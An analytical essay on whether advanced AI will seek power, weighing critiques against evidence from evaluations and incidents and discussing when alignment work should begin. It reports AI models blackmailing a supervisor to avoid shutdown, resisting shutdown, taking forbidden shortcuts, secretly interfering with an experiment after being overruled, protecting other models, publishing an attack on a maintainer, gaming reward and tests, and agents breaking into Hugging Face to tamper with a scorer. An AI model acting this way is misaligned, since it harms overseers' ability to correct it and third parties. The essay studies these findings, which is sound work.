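*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, provides some evidence for Carlsmith's idea that planning can be a by-product. The researchers examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model wrote the first word of the second line, it was already representing "rabbit" and "habit" as possible final words. Because it writes one word at a time, it could have improvised until the end of the line and then looked for a rhyme, which is roughly what the researchers had expected.

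The researchers then changed these representations to test whether they affected what the model wrote. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green", although this didn't rhyme. So the model had picked the last word in advance and was writing towards it, although nobody had set out to build a planner.

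This result counts against the claim that a system trained to predict the next word can't plan ahead, but it is weak evidence about distant goals. The plan covered a single line of verse, and the user set the task. The experiment gives no reason to think that the model had any goal beyond finishing the couplet, or that it would have resisted interruption.

### What companies have built

Developers now train models in ways that encourage planning, rather than just waiting for it to appear by itself. Bengio writes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) that the leading models go through "agentic training", in which they learn by trial and error to complete tasks by using software and dealing with people. The training makes successful actions more likely, so the models come to choose actions by their effects. When Bengio writes that models "seek" things, he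 means only this, and he makes no claim about consciousness. Carlsmith's definition of a planning agent doesn't require more than choosing actions in this way.

AI models can complete much longer tasks than they could in 2023. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates a horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20 percent. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview reached that limit in the spring of 2026, so these tests can't reliably measure how much further the newest models have advanced.

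These figures measure the length of tasks, not how far ahead an AI's goals extend, but they make it hard to argue that useful AI will be limited to single short conversations. A model usually can't finish a four-hour programming job with one answer. It has to try something, look at the result and change its approach.

People still supervise much of this work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's research agents completed successfully. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate. If the estimate is roughly right, people are keeping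 the strategic decisions, as Drexler expected, but quickly handing over more of the other work.

Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) summarises an interview in which Bengio acknowledged that most leading laboratories were still betting on agents, under pressure to make profits soon and cut costs. He proposes Scientist AI as a way to change course, but doesn't predict that companies will adopt it if left alone.

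### LeCun's planner

LeCun is strongly sceptical of an AI takeover, yet he wants to build planning agents and considers poor planning a weakness of language models. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system that generates a possible sequence of actions, predicts the results with a model of the world, and calculates a cost that measures how bad those results would be. The system searches for the sequence with the lowest cost, carries out the first part, and then observes the world again. Engineers would permanently fix part of the cost calculation, and another part would learn to estimate costs further in the future.

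The guardrails he has described since then fit into this design as objectives that the system can't change. Its planning would always have to take them into account, whereas a language model's good behaviour depends on what it learned in training. Engineers could also read the built-in objectives, which they can't do with any goals a language model may have. Despite these advantages, the system would be a planning agent by any definition in this debate, and a more deliberate one than today's language models. It would choose whichever plan scored best on its objectives, including plans its designers hadn't thought of, just as the coffee robot locks the kitchen door when its penalty covers only the switch.

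LeCun's case therefore depends on whether engineers can write guardrails that still work when a very capable planner looks for the easiest way to satisfy them, since he can't reassure people by saying that advanced AI won't plan.

### Not needed, but built

The claim that advanced AI doesn't need planning agents is plausible but unproven. No argument in this debate establishes that intelligence requires goals, and translation systems and chatbots have repeatedly done work with less planning than people expected it to require. The case is weaker for long projects in unfamiliar conditions, where someone or something has to decide what to do next when the first attempt fails. Leaving those decisions to people makes the work slow, and a collection of services that makes them may itself be an agent. Scientist AI could perhaps do much of the thinking for such projects, but LawZero has not yet shown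 that the system can compete with the agents that companies already sell.

The claim that people won't build planning agents is false if "planning agents" means systems that choose actions by their predicted effects over several hours of work. Companies train such systems on purpose, and customers pay for them. The claim could still be true of agents that plan over years with little supervision, though Gwern's and Carlsmith's arguments about usefulness apply to them too. As with the flammable tables, companies have enough reason to build planners if they are the cheapest way to get the work done, even if they aren't the only way.

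## What tests and incidents show about current systems

Companies now sell systems that plan over hours of work, so researchers can give a model a task, threaten to shut it down, and watch what it does. But the same behavior can have several causes. A model that sabotages its own shutdown may be trying to survive for its own sake or to finish its task. It may also be continuing a familiar kind of story about machines, or it may have misunderstood which instruction took priority. These explanations lead to different predictions and have different implications for the critics' claims about evolved drives.

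| Explanation | When the behaviour should stop | What it would mean for the evolutionary critique |
|---|---|---|
| A wish for power or survival as such | Only when something matters more to the model | AI can have such a drive without having evolved |
| Power as a means to a task | When power no longer helps, for example because the task is finished | Evolved drives aren't the only source of power-seeking |
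| Imitation of human writing | When the situation stops resembling one in which people or fictional machines act this way | The drive may have come from evolution, but AI can pick it up anyway |
| Ambiguous instructions | When the instructions say what takes priority | None |

The planning critique is harder to test. A single refusal to shut down doesn't require much planning, so it is weaker evidence against the critique than agents carrying out long plans to gain power would be.

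### Blackmail in a fictional company

In Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", models worked for fictional companies and could read the staff's emails. In a scenario that Thorstad describes, Claude could infer from the emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates of 96 percent for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 percent for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1. In a deliberately extreme variant, most models were willing to cancel an emergency alert that would have saved an executive's life, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how people can interrupt AI agents.

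The researchers tested 16 models and wrote, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that models from every developer did such things in at least some cases when there was no other way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. The rates therefore measure what models do in that situation, and we can't use them to estimate how often a model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office.

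One variant helps to separate the explanations. The researchers gave the models no particular goal and told each one that its replacement would have the same aims. A model that believed this and valued survival only as a means to its aims should have accepted the replacement, as the coffee robot should if another robot will bring the coffee just as reliably. Most models still resorted to blackmail. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical, which may reflect a wish to survive or an imitation of one. Others expressed doubt that the replacement would have the same aims, which is an instrumental reason to resist it. The researchers suspected a mixture of causes.

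According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic says that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on these tests, meaning that it never resorted to blackmail. This is good evidence that the behaviour isn't inevitable, but a perfect score may only reflect training on similar scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on artificial scenarios of the same kind, but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in very different situations.

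### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade used a simpler test. They asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message warning that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

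The models resisted far less often when the user's message told them to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time when it was also told to shut down even if this interfered with its task, and 2 percent of the time when it was told that this instruction took priority over all others.

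In an apparently opposite result, Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's resistance to shutdown rose from 93 to 97 percent under stricter instructions. Where the instruction appears may explain the difference. *The Law of Stop* reports that most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the developers' standing instructions rather than in the user's message.

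Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suspected that the models were confused. In the original set-up, Gemini 2.5 Pro had often raised the possibility that the warning was part of the puzzle. The team told three models that shutdown took priority and explained how to comply. Thorstad reports that the models then stopped resisting, even when told that a more capable system would replace them. When the team asked for the shutdown only after the models had finished the maths problems, all three also complied every time.

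These results count strongly against a robust wish to survive. But the instrumental argument also predicts the last one, since a coffee robot that has delivered the coffee has no more reason to stay on. Clearer instructions don't rule out instrumental reasoning either. A model given them might still recognise that shutdown would prevent it from finishing, but care more about obeying. In the earlier comparison, the instruction raises H, the expected loss from resisting, above G, the gain from completing the task.

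According to Live Science, Palisade's researchers accept that ambiguity may be part of the explanation but say it can't be all of it. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* attributes such behaviour to systems pursuing goals when they have tools and understand their situation, rather than to a survival instinct. These explanations may overlap, since a model that resists to finish its maths problems, because nobody made clear that it should stop, is both pursuing a task and misreading its instructions.

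Thorstad gives four reasons for not inferring much about catastrophe from Palisade's results:

- The models weren't doing anything that would cause significant harm.
- It was a single study of a single task.
- Most of the resistance that survived an instruction to allow shutdown came from Grok 4.
- Clearer instructions eliminated resistance in the DeepMind team's experiments.

All four are reasonable. But Thorstad also says it is unsurprising that models resisted shutdown when told only to complete a task, because nothing indicated that shutdown would do anything except interrupt the task. This is a small example of the instrumental argument, whose defenders worry that people will forget to give an AI system an instruction it needs, or give one it misreads, when the system is doing something more dangerous than maths.

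### Lessons from a chimpanzee

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", and many people thought apes would soon be able to converse. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's signs.

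Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute say that research on scheming too often relies on anecdotes, lacks hypotheses, control conditions and a clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes models in human terms without justification. They want better evidence because they take seriously the possibility that AI systems could scheme or even threaten humanity.

They apply these criticisms to both kinds of test described above. The blackmail scenario left the model few other ways to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure, so it is weak evidence of how common such behaviour would be elsewhere. They argue that the model in the shutdown test had conflicting instructions and wavered between them. A model told to recommend one dessert, but also informed that another was better, might waver in the same way without anyone considering it a threat to humanity.

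The criticism of the blackmail scenario is right about how common the behavior is. The dessert comparison is less convincing, because the conflict between desserts is specific to that example, whereas almost any unfinished task conflicts with being switched off. It also matters which instruction the model disobeys, because a model that prevents its own shutdown becomes harder to correct, while people can still correct one that recommends the wrong dessert.

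Summerfield and colleagues also compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being willing to hurt anyone. This is a good reason not to infer lasting desires from one performance. But an AI agent playing a role could still cause harm, because its tools, unlike an actor's props, may be real.

Researchers have since tried to build tests that meet some of these objections. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for self-preservation in logically inconsistent decisions. A model might recommend replacing an old system with a better one when it is cast as the better one, but find reasons against the same replacement when cast as the old one. Such a test wouldn't require blackmail or threats.

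### Shortcuts in ordinary work

Another way to meet the criticism is to vary one feature of a realistic task at a time. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven tasks that a remote office assistant might do. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that would help complete it. One shortcut took computing credits from another team without the required approval, and another interfered with a scheduled shutdown. In most versions, policy forbade the shortcut. The researchers varied whether anyone was watching, how important success was, and whether the official procedure worked.

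The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases. Their combined rate, calculated from the published totals, was about 17 percent, compared with about 2 percent for the other eight models. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 85 percent of the cases.

The rate rose most, by 15.7 percentage points (about 33 extra cases in 210 runs), when the official procedure didn't work and the model could complete its task only by breaking the rules. Stressing that success was critical had no comparable effect. These results fit the instrumental explanation better than a general wish for power, since the models mostly didn't take the shortcut when they had another way to finish. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues add that taking a shortcut need not involve strategic planning against human interests. Some of the behaviours they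 count, such as leaving hidden notes for later sessions, are only loosely related to power.

The low overall rate supports Thorstad's view that a model may identify an action as useful and still not take it. But all the models had been through safety training, so the rate doesn't show how they would behave by default.

### Will newer models stop when asked?

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models on a simpler request. The researchers took recordings of an AI agent at work, mostly on programming problems, inserted a message telling the agent to stop, and observed how each model responded. The models could check whether the message came from an authorised person. One of the researchers, Elliott Thornley, proposed training agents not to care how long they run.

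In 63,000 trials, models failed to stop 0.8 percent of the time overall on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems; 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks; and 1.4 percent in recorded sessions with real developers. These rates are much lower than Palisade's, even though they include any continued work and Palisade counted only successful resistance. But the tasks and instructions differed, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from better models.

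In smaller experiments, Biyani and colleagues removed the models' ability to check who had sent the request. They also planted fake stop requests, which the models should not obey, in files the models read while working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Failed to stop, could check | Failed to stop, could not check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
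| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Claude Fable 5 always stopped when it could check the shutdown request, and it ignored nearly all the fake ones, so it was probably cautious about who was giving orders. The middle column alone would make it look quite resistant to shutdown, because in a test without a way to check, this caution can easily look like a wish to keep running. Gemini 3.1 Pro was too easy to shut down, since it would usually stop for anyone who planted a message in its files.

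Doubts about authority don't explain every failure. In the sessions with real developers, 61 percent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. A separate AI system sorted the reasons models gave. On Terminal-Bench 2, 39 percent of the failures involved suspicion about the request, and in 22 percent the model put the task first. On SWE-bench, models gave no justification for more than half of the failures. When Kimi K3 received a message telling it to stop because it had used 95 percent of its budget, it replied that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". DeepSeek's failure rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6 percent near the start of the recordings to 6.1 percent near the end.

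Kimi's reply is hard to interpret as a wish for survival or power. It seems more like a decision to finish the task before complying with the request. This behavior can still hurt people, and the model keeps going because of its task, as the instrumental argument predicts. But ignoring a request is much less than preventing people from enforcing it.

### Disobedience on principle

Some models override people for reasons that have little to do with finishing the assigned task. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) followed up Anthropic's earlier study with newer models and new scenarios. In one scenario, the model is a research agent at an AI company that is about to run an experiment intended to remove another model's ability to report on its own inner states. According to the backstory, the agent has already objected and its manager has overruled it.

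Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and none of the other ten models did so across 200 runs. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, but told the team.

Taking a decision away from the people responsible for it is a modest form of power-seeking, though here the apparent motive was concern for the other model. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes related cases in which models protected other models from shutdown, often without any explicit incentive. Such behaviour is easier to explain as something models learned from people, who often protect others, than as a means to complete a task. It also complicates Thorstad's argument that scruples would restrain an AI system. Scruples about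 robbing banks would restrain it, but moral objections to its instructions may lead it to take control.

Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates because they searched deliberately for failures and adjusted this scenario while testing mainly Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini's output mentioned that it might be in a test, but the model interfered secretly about as often in those runs (7 of 12) as in the others (4 of 8). In the backstory, the model had already objected, so it may have been playing the character it was given.

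Their report also mentions a case outside the laboratory. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected a contribution from an AI agent. The agent then published an attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. It was trying to gain influence over a person who stood in its way, much as the models did in the fictional company.

### What reinforcement learning adds

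If these behaviours help models complete tasks, training that rewards only success might make the behaviours more common. In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues designed the InstrumentalEval benchmark to compare models trained by reinforcement learning with models trained on human feedback. But differences between finished models are hard to interpret, because companies' training methods also differ in many other ways.

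Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson avoided this problem in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) by running the benchmark on 16 successive versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. The model's developers had published versions from many points in its training. The benchmark has 76 tasks about behaviours such as evading shutdown, copying oneself and deception, and another AI model judges the answers.

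| Stage of training | Share of answers showing instrumental behaviour |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25% |
| After learning which of two answers people prefer | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 12% |

The rate had already risen before reinforcement learning began, and the finished model had a lower rate than the earliest version. Between those two versions, the behaviour disappeared in 13 tasks and appeared in 3. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2 percent of the time. In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 36 to 22 percent over the same period.

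This counts against Palisade's suggestion that reinforcement learning on maths and code itself teaches models to avoid shutdown. But a second judge agreed with the first on only 69 percent of answers on average, and 55 percent at the peak, so the exact rates are unreliable. The benchmark also measures what a model writes rather than what it does. Above all, the training rewarded correct answers to self-contained problems, which give a model little opportunity to benefit from power. Training on long tasks with real tools might have a different effect.

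### Coherent plans or a hot mess

A model that pursues the wrong goal is most dangerous if it does so consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail that way or just behave erratically. They gave models the same problem many times and divided their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that remains when we average the model's attempts, so it is large if the model makes the same mistake every time. Variance measures how much the attempts differ from one another. The measure of incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if every attempt fails in the same way, and close to 1 if the attempts miss in different directions but their average is almost right.

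Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming problems and questions about AI risk. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors became, even when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same problem. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions they tended to be less coherent, although that trend was noisy. The researchers expect future failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal.

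This weakens the case for seeing AI as a machine that pursues one goal through every step of a long task. However, the measure compares separate attempts and doesn't show whether any single attempt follows a plan. Suppose a model should never sabotage its overseers but does so in 1 run out of 100. If we score sabotage as 1 and good behaviour as 0, the average is 0.01, so bias² is 0.0001 and variance is 0.0099. By this measure, the error would be 99 percent incoherent, even if the model carefully planned the sabotage from beginning to end. In a million runs, it would sabotage its overseers about 10,000 times.

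The models were also old by autumn 2026. By then, investigators knew of a case in which AI agents had pursued a shared aim for days.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well they can exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. OpenAI let METR study the agents' messages and written reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed to carry out the attack mainly to understand how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

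Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had tasks that the benchmark's designers had unintentionally made impossible. They wanted to get a passing score anyway by tricking or tampering with the scorer. Much of their effort went into getting past a check on how they had obtained their answers. They had read about this check, but OpenAI hadn't implemented it. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a post that some agents joined the attack to find solutions to their own tasks or to obtain shared infrastructure and login details. Agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

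The agents sought power, at least in a modest sense. In this debate, power means having things that are useful for a great many purposes, and the agents obtained access to another company's computers, login details and the help of hundreds of other agents. Knowing how one scorer works hardly counts, because it is useful for little except passing one test. One agent directed much of the research into cheating and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. The agents' written reasons were mostly about getting a better score.

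A wish for survival doesn't explain the attack well, because some agents deliberately ended their own runs, or risked failing their tasks, to gather information for the others. Some of these agents believed they had already disqualified themselves, so, like Tarsney's agent with poor prospects, they had little to lose from a risky attempt. The impossible tasks also recall *Instrumental Choices*, in which models broke the rules most often when they couldn't finish honestly.

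The attack undermines the claim that a machine would need an evolved drive before it sought power. It also makes it hard to rely on short tasks for safety, since only about three days passed between the first message on the main board and the height of the attack. LeCun said the agents had done exactly what people asked of them, but METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside the scope of their assigned tasks. The agents were also unlike Pinker's machine, which misunderstands its instructions. People had asked for a high score and presumably assumed that the agents would not break into another company to get one.

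A defender of the critiques could point out that most of this activity came from one unusual system, which OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model". GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, accounted for roughly 5 percent. But persistence is useful in a product, so other companies may well train for it too. The agents had also been assigned to look for security weaknesses, and a model assigned to sort invoices might never attempt an attack.

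METR's conclusions about motives are provisional. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what causes its behaviour, although in this case the messages, written reasoning and actions are mostly consistent. The investigation also covered only the period up to 13 July, and the agents under investigation continued their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after that.

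The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second question is close to the one that separates Goal Pursuit from Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. These agents were willing to harm a company for a test score, but nobody knows what they would have refused to do.

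## What the critiques imply for starting alignment work early

The main argument for starting alignment work early is that trial and error, the usual way to make a new technology safe, might not work for advanced AI. If a drug makes patients ill, doctors report it, the regulator withdraws the drug, and the manufacturer learns from the mistake. But an AI system that sought power might hide its aims and resist withdrawal. If it cared about the distant future, it could behave well in tests so that its developers released it, and by the time it misbehaved, people might be unable to stop it. In that case, researchers would have to learn how to prevent such behaviour before anyone built a system capable of it.

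### What would remain if the critics were right

Carlsmith accepts that trial and error could work. He thinks serious failures could lead to recalls, new laws or even international bans, much as nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in the US. But he also describes ways correction could fail. AI might improve so quickly that people had little time to learn from each failure. Safe methods might reduce performance and put cautious developers at a disadvantage. A misaligned system with long-term goals might keep behaving well for years after its release, until other AI systems had disrupted society enough to improve its chances of gaining power.

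Only the system that waits for years needs long-term goals. The table shows how each critique would affect this reason for safety work and others.

| Problem | If AI has no evolved drives | If AI has only short goal horizons |
|---|---|---|
| A system hides its aims for years and then takes power | Remains, since hiding could serve any long-term goal | Mostly disappears |
| A system resists shutdown or grabs resources during a task | Remains, since both could help with the task | Remains for long tasks |
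| Training rewards the wrong behaviour | Remains | Remains |
| People use AI to do harm | Remains | Remains |

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei describes a training error that has little to do with power. Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, apparently concluded that it was a bad person, and began to misbehave in other ways. The researchers solved the problem by telling Claude that it was welcome to cheat, because cheating would help them understand the environments better.

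The critiques give no reason to expect fewer errors of this kind. But Anthropic found and fixed this one by trial and error. So if the critics are right, most alignment work will still be useful, but much of it can wait until the problems appear.

Misuse is different because the first serious case could be a catastrophe. Amodei worries most about biological weapons. Few people who could make such weapons have wanted to, and he fears that AI will give the ability to people who already have the motive. Work to prevent misuse can't wait for a first failure, but much of it isn't alignment work in the usual sense, because an AI system that always did what its user wanted would make the problem worse.

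### How sure a critic would have to be

Suppose someone is 80 percent confident in the evolutionary critique and 70 percent confident in the planning critique, and thinks either one alone would rule out dangerous power-seeking. If the critiques are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 percent. If they tend to fail together, it could be as high as 20 percent. Some connection seems likely, since training on long, difficult tasks could teach a system both to plan and to notice that power is useful.

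It is also doubtful that the evolutionary critique would be enough by itself. A system without evolved drives might still seek power because power is useful, or because the system imitates people. Suppose the chance of this is 25 percent even if the critics are right about evolution. The chance that we can rely on the evolutionary critique is then only 60 percent (0.8 × 0.75). The chance that we can rely on neither critique rises to 12 percent if they are independent, and could be as high as 30 percent if they aren't.

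None of these figures is the probability of a catastrophe, because people might still solve the problem in time. If there is a 6 percent chance that both critiques fail, and a one in five chance that people then don't solve the problem in time, the chance of catastrophe is 1.2 percent.

Carlsmith made a more detailed estimate in 2021. He gave each of his six premises a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them:

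| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 21% |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Someone who found the planning critique persuasive might lower the incentives premise from 80 to 40 percent, which would halve the result to about 2.6 percent. Someone who preferred the evolutionary critique might lower the power-seeking premise from 65 to 20 percent, which would give about 1.6 percent. Making both changes gives about 0.8 percent, or 1 in 125, which is still a high risk for a disaster of this size. Carlsmith's figures already allow for part of the planning critique, because his 20 percent chance that the incentives premise is false comes mainly from the possibility that planning will be less useful than it seems.

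Someone who thinks recent progress has settled the possibility and incentives premises would raise the estimate. Treating both as certain and keeping the other four figures gives about 10 percent. Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10 percent in May 2022, before most of that progress, and the note announcing the change gives only the new total.

He asks readers not to rely heavily on any of these numbers. When he tried low and high guesses for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. He also admits that the people he discusses the subject with most are heavily selected for being worried about it.

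### Reasons to wait

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation on Mars is very distant and easy to see coming. Human-level AI seems much less distant now than it did in 2015, and even LeCun expects it. The comparison would still be reassuring if dangerous AI were easy to see coming, but a dangerous system that behaved well in order to be released would be harder to notice than overpopulation.

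LeCun expects engineers to make AI safe as they build it. He said in 2023 that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Some of OpenAI's experience supports him. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained for long tasks, that failed in ways the company's existing tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access to it, used the failures to design new tests, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring before restoring limited access. Those tests would have been hard to design before such a model existed. But this kind of correction works only if people notice the failures and can recover from them. That was also true of the attack on Hugging Face, but the attack affected another company before it could be corrected.

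Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform society over decades, because organisations adapt slowly. They want governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence could do a lot of damage if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. This is an argument for a different kind of early work, such as better computer security, which helps against criminals, careless companies and power-seeking agents alike. People can agree to fund such work even if they disagree about power-seeking. But resilience would help much less if people permanently lost control of AI.

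Thorstad objects that the argument from power-seeking is too weak for the attention it gets. He cites the British government's 2023 summit, a California bill, and the more than $600 million that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute received to work on existential risk from AI. He says doubts about the argument make spending on poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive.

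He is right that a small chance of catastrophe doesn't justify unlimited spending. Suppose the chance is 1.2 percent, as in the earlier example, and a programme of early research would eliminate a tenth of it. With 8 billion people alive, the programme would save 9.6 million lives on average. If a charity can save a life for $5,000, the research would be the better use of money at any cost below $48 billion. But if it would eliminate only one ten-thousandth of the risk, the limit falls to $48 million. So people who agree about the probability of catastrophe can still disagree about early work if they disagree about how much it would help.

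Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that a higher estimate of the risk doesn't always strengthen the case for reducing it either. Suppose humanity faces the same risk of extinction in every century. If that risk is 20 percent, humanity will survive another 4 centuries on average, and halving the risk in this century alone adds half a century. If the risk is 2 percent, the average is 49 centuries, and halving this century's risk also adds half a century. The gain is no larger when the risk is higher because some later danger will probably destroy what early work saved.

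This matters mostly to people who support early work for the sake of distant generations, and it depends on the risk staying high. If AI brings a 20 percent risk of extinction this century and every later century has a risk of only 0.1 percent, halving this century's risk adds about 100 centuries to humanity's expected future. For people who care mainly about those alive today, a higher risk is a stronger reason to act, whatever happens later.

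### Which work to do first

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) asked when different kinds of work are worth most. His main reason for waiting is that the distant future is hard to predict. Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safe and then learn that it wasn't the kind that mattered, or that others would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

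Other work is more valuable when done early. Changing the direction of a field helps more before everyone has gone the wrong way. Skills last for the rest of a career, and an hour of recruiting might lead to a hundred hours of work later. Some research must also happen in sequence, so adding more people at the end can't make up for a late start, although Ord was least certain of this point. He made an exception for specific research that helps people find out whether a risk is credible or where to focus. Much of the research on shutdown resistance and reward hacking fits that description.

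When Ord wrote this, he expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. In his 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, he gives 2038 as his median date for AI that would double the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. His 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He argues that we can't wait for this uncertainty to go away, because it will probably last until the events are upon us, when only crude responses will be possible.

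Suppose solving alignment takes five discoveries, each of which takes two years and builds on the one before. If researchers start in 2026, they finish in 2036, shortly before Ord's median date. Waiting until 2031 to start moves the finish to 2041, which is more likely than not to be too late. The reason for waiting is also weaker now that researchers can experiment on the systems companies sell.

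Ord warns against planning only for the near future. He wants governments and academics to prepare more for AI that arrives early, but suspects that people who already work on AI safety may be focusing too much on that possibility. Founding a research field or training students takes years to produce results, and these efforts can achieve more if advanced AI arrives later. Technology and politics would also have more time to change, so work that depends on the details of today's models may be useless by then.

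### Someone has to choose the safe design

The planning critique is a reason to start alignment work early. Anyone who expects advanced AI to be safe because it doesn't need long-term goals is relying on people to build it without them, and developing such designs is itself alignment work. MONA, which trains a system to optimise one step at a time, sacrifices some performance, and Scientist AI, the predictor without goals, still lacks important parts. It will also be easier to get companies to adopt such designs before they have built their products around other ones.

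Having most companies stick to short-horizon designs may not be enough. If ten companies each have an independent 95 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one doesn't is about 40 percent. If longer horizons make better products, the others will face pressure to follow. Carlsmith expects this problem with any safety method that makes systems more expensive or less capable, unless companies or governments coordinate.

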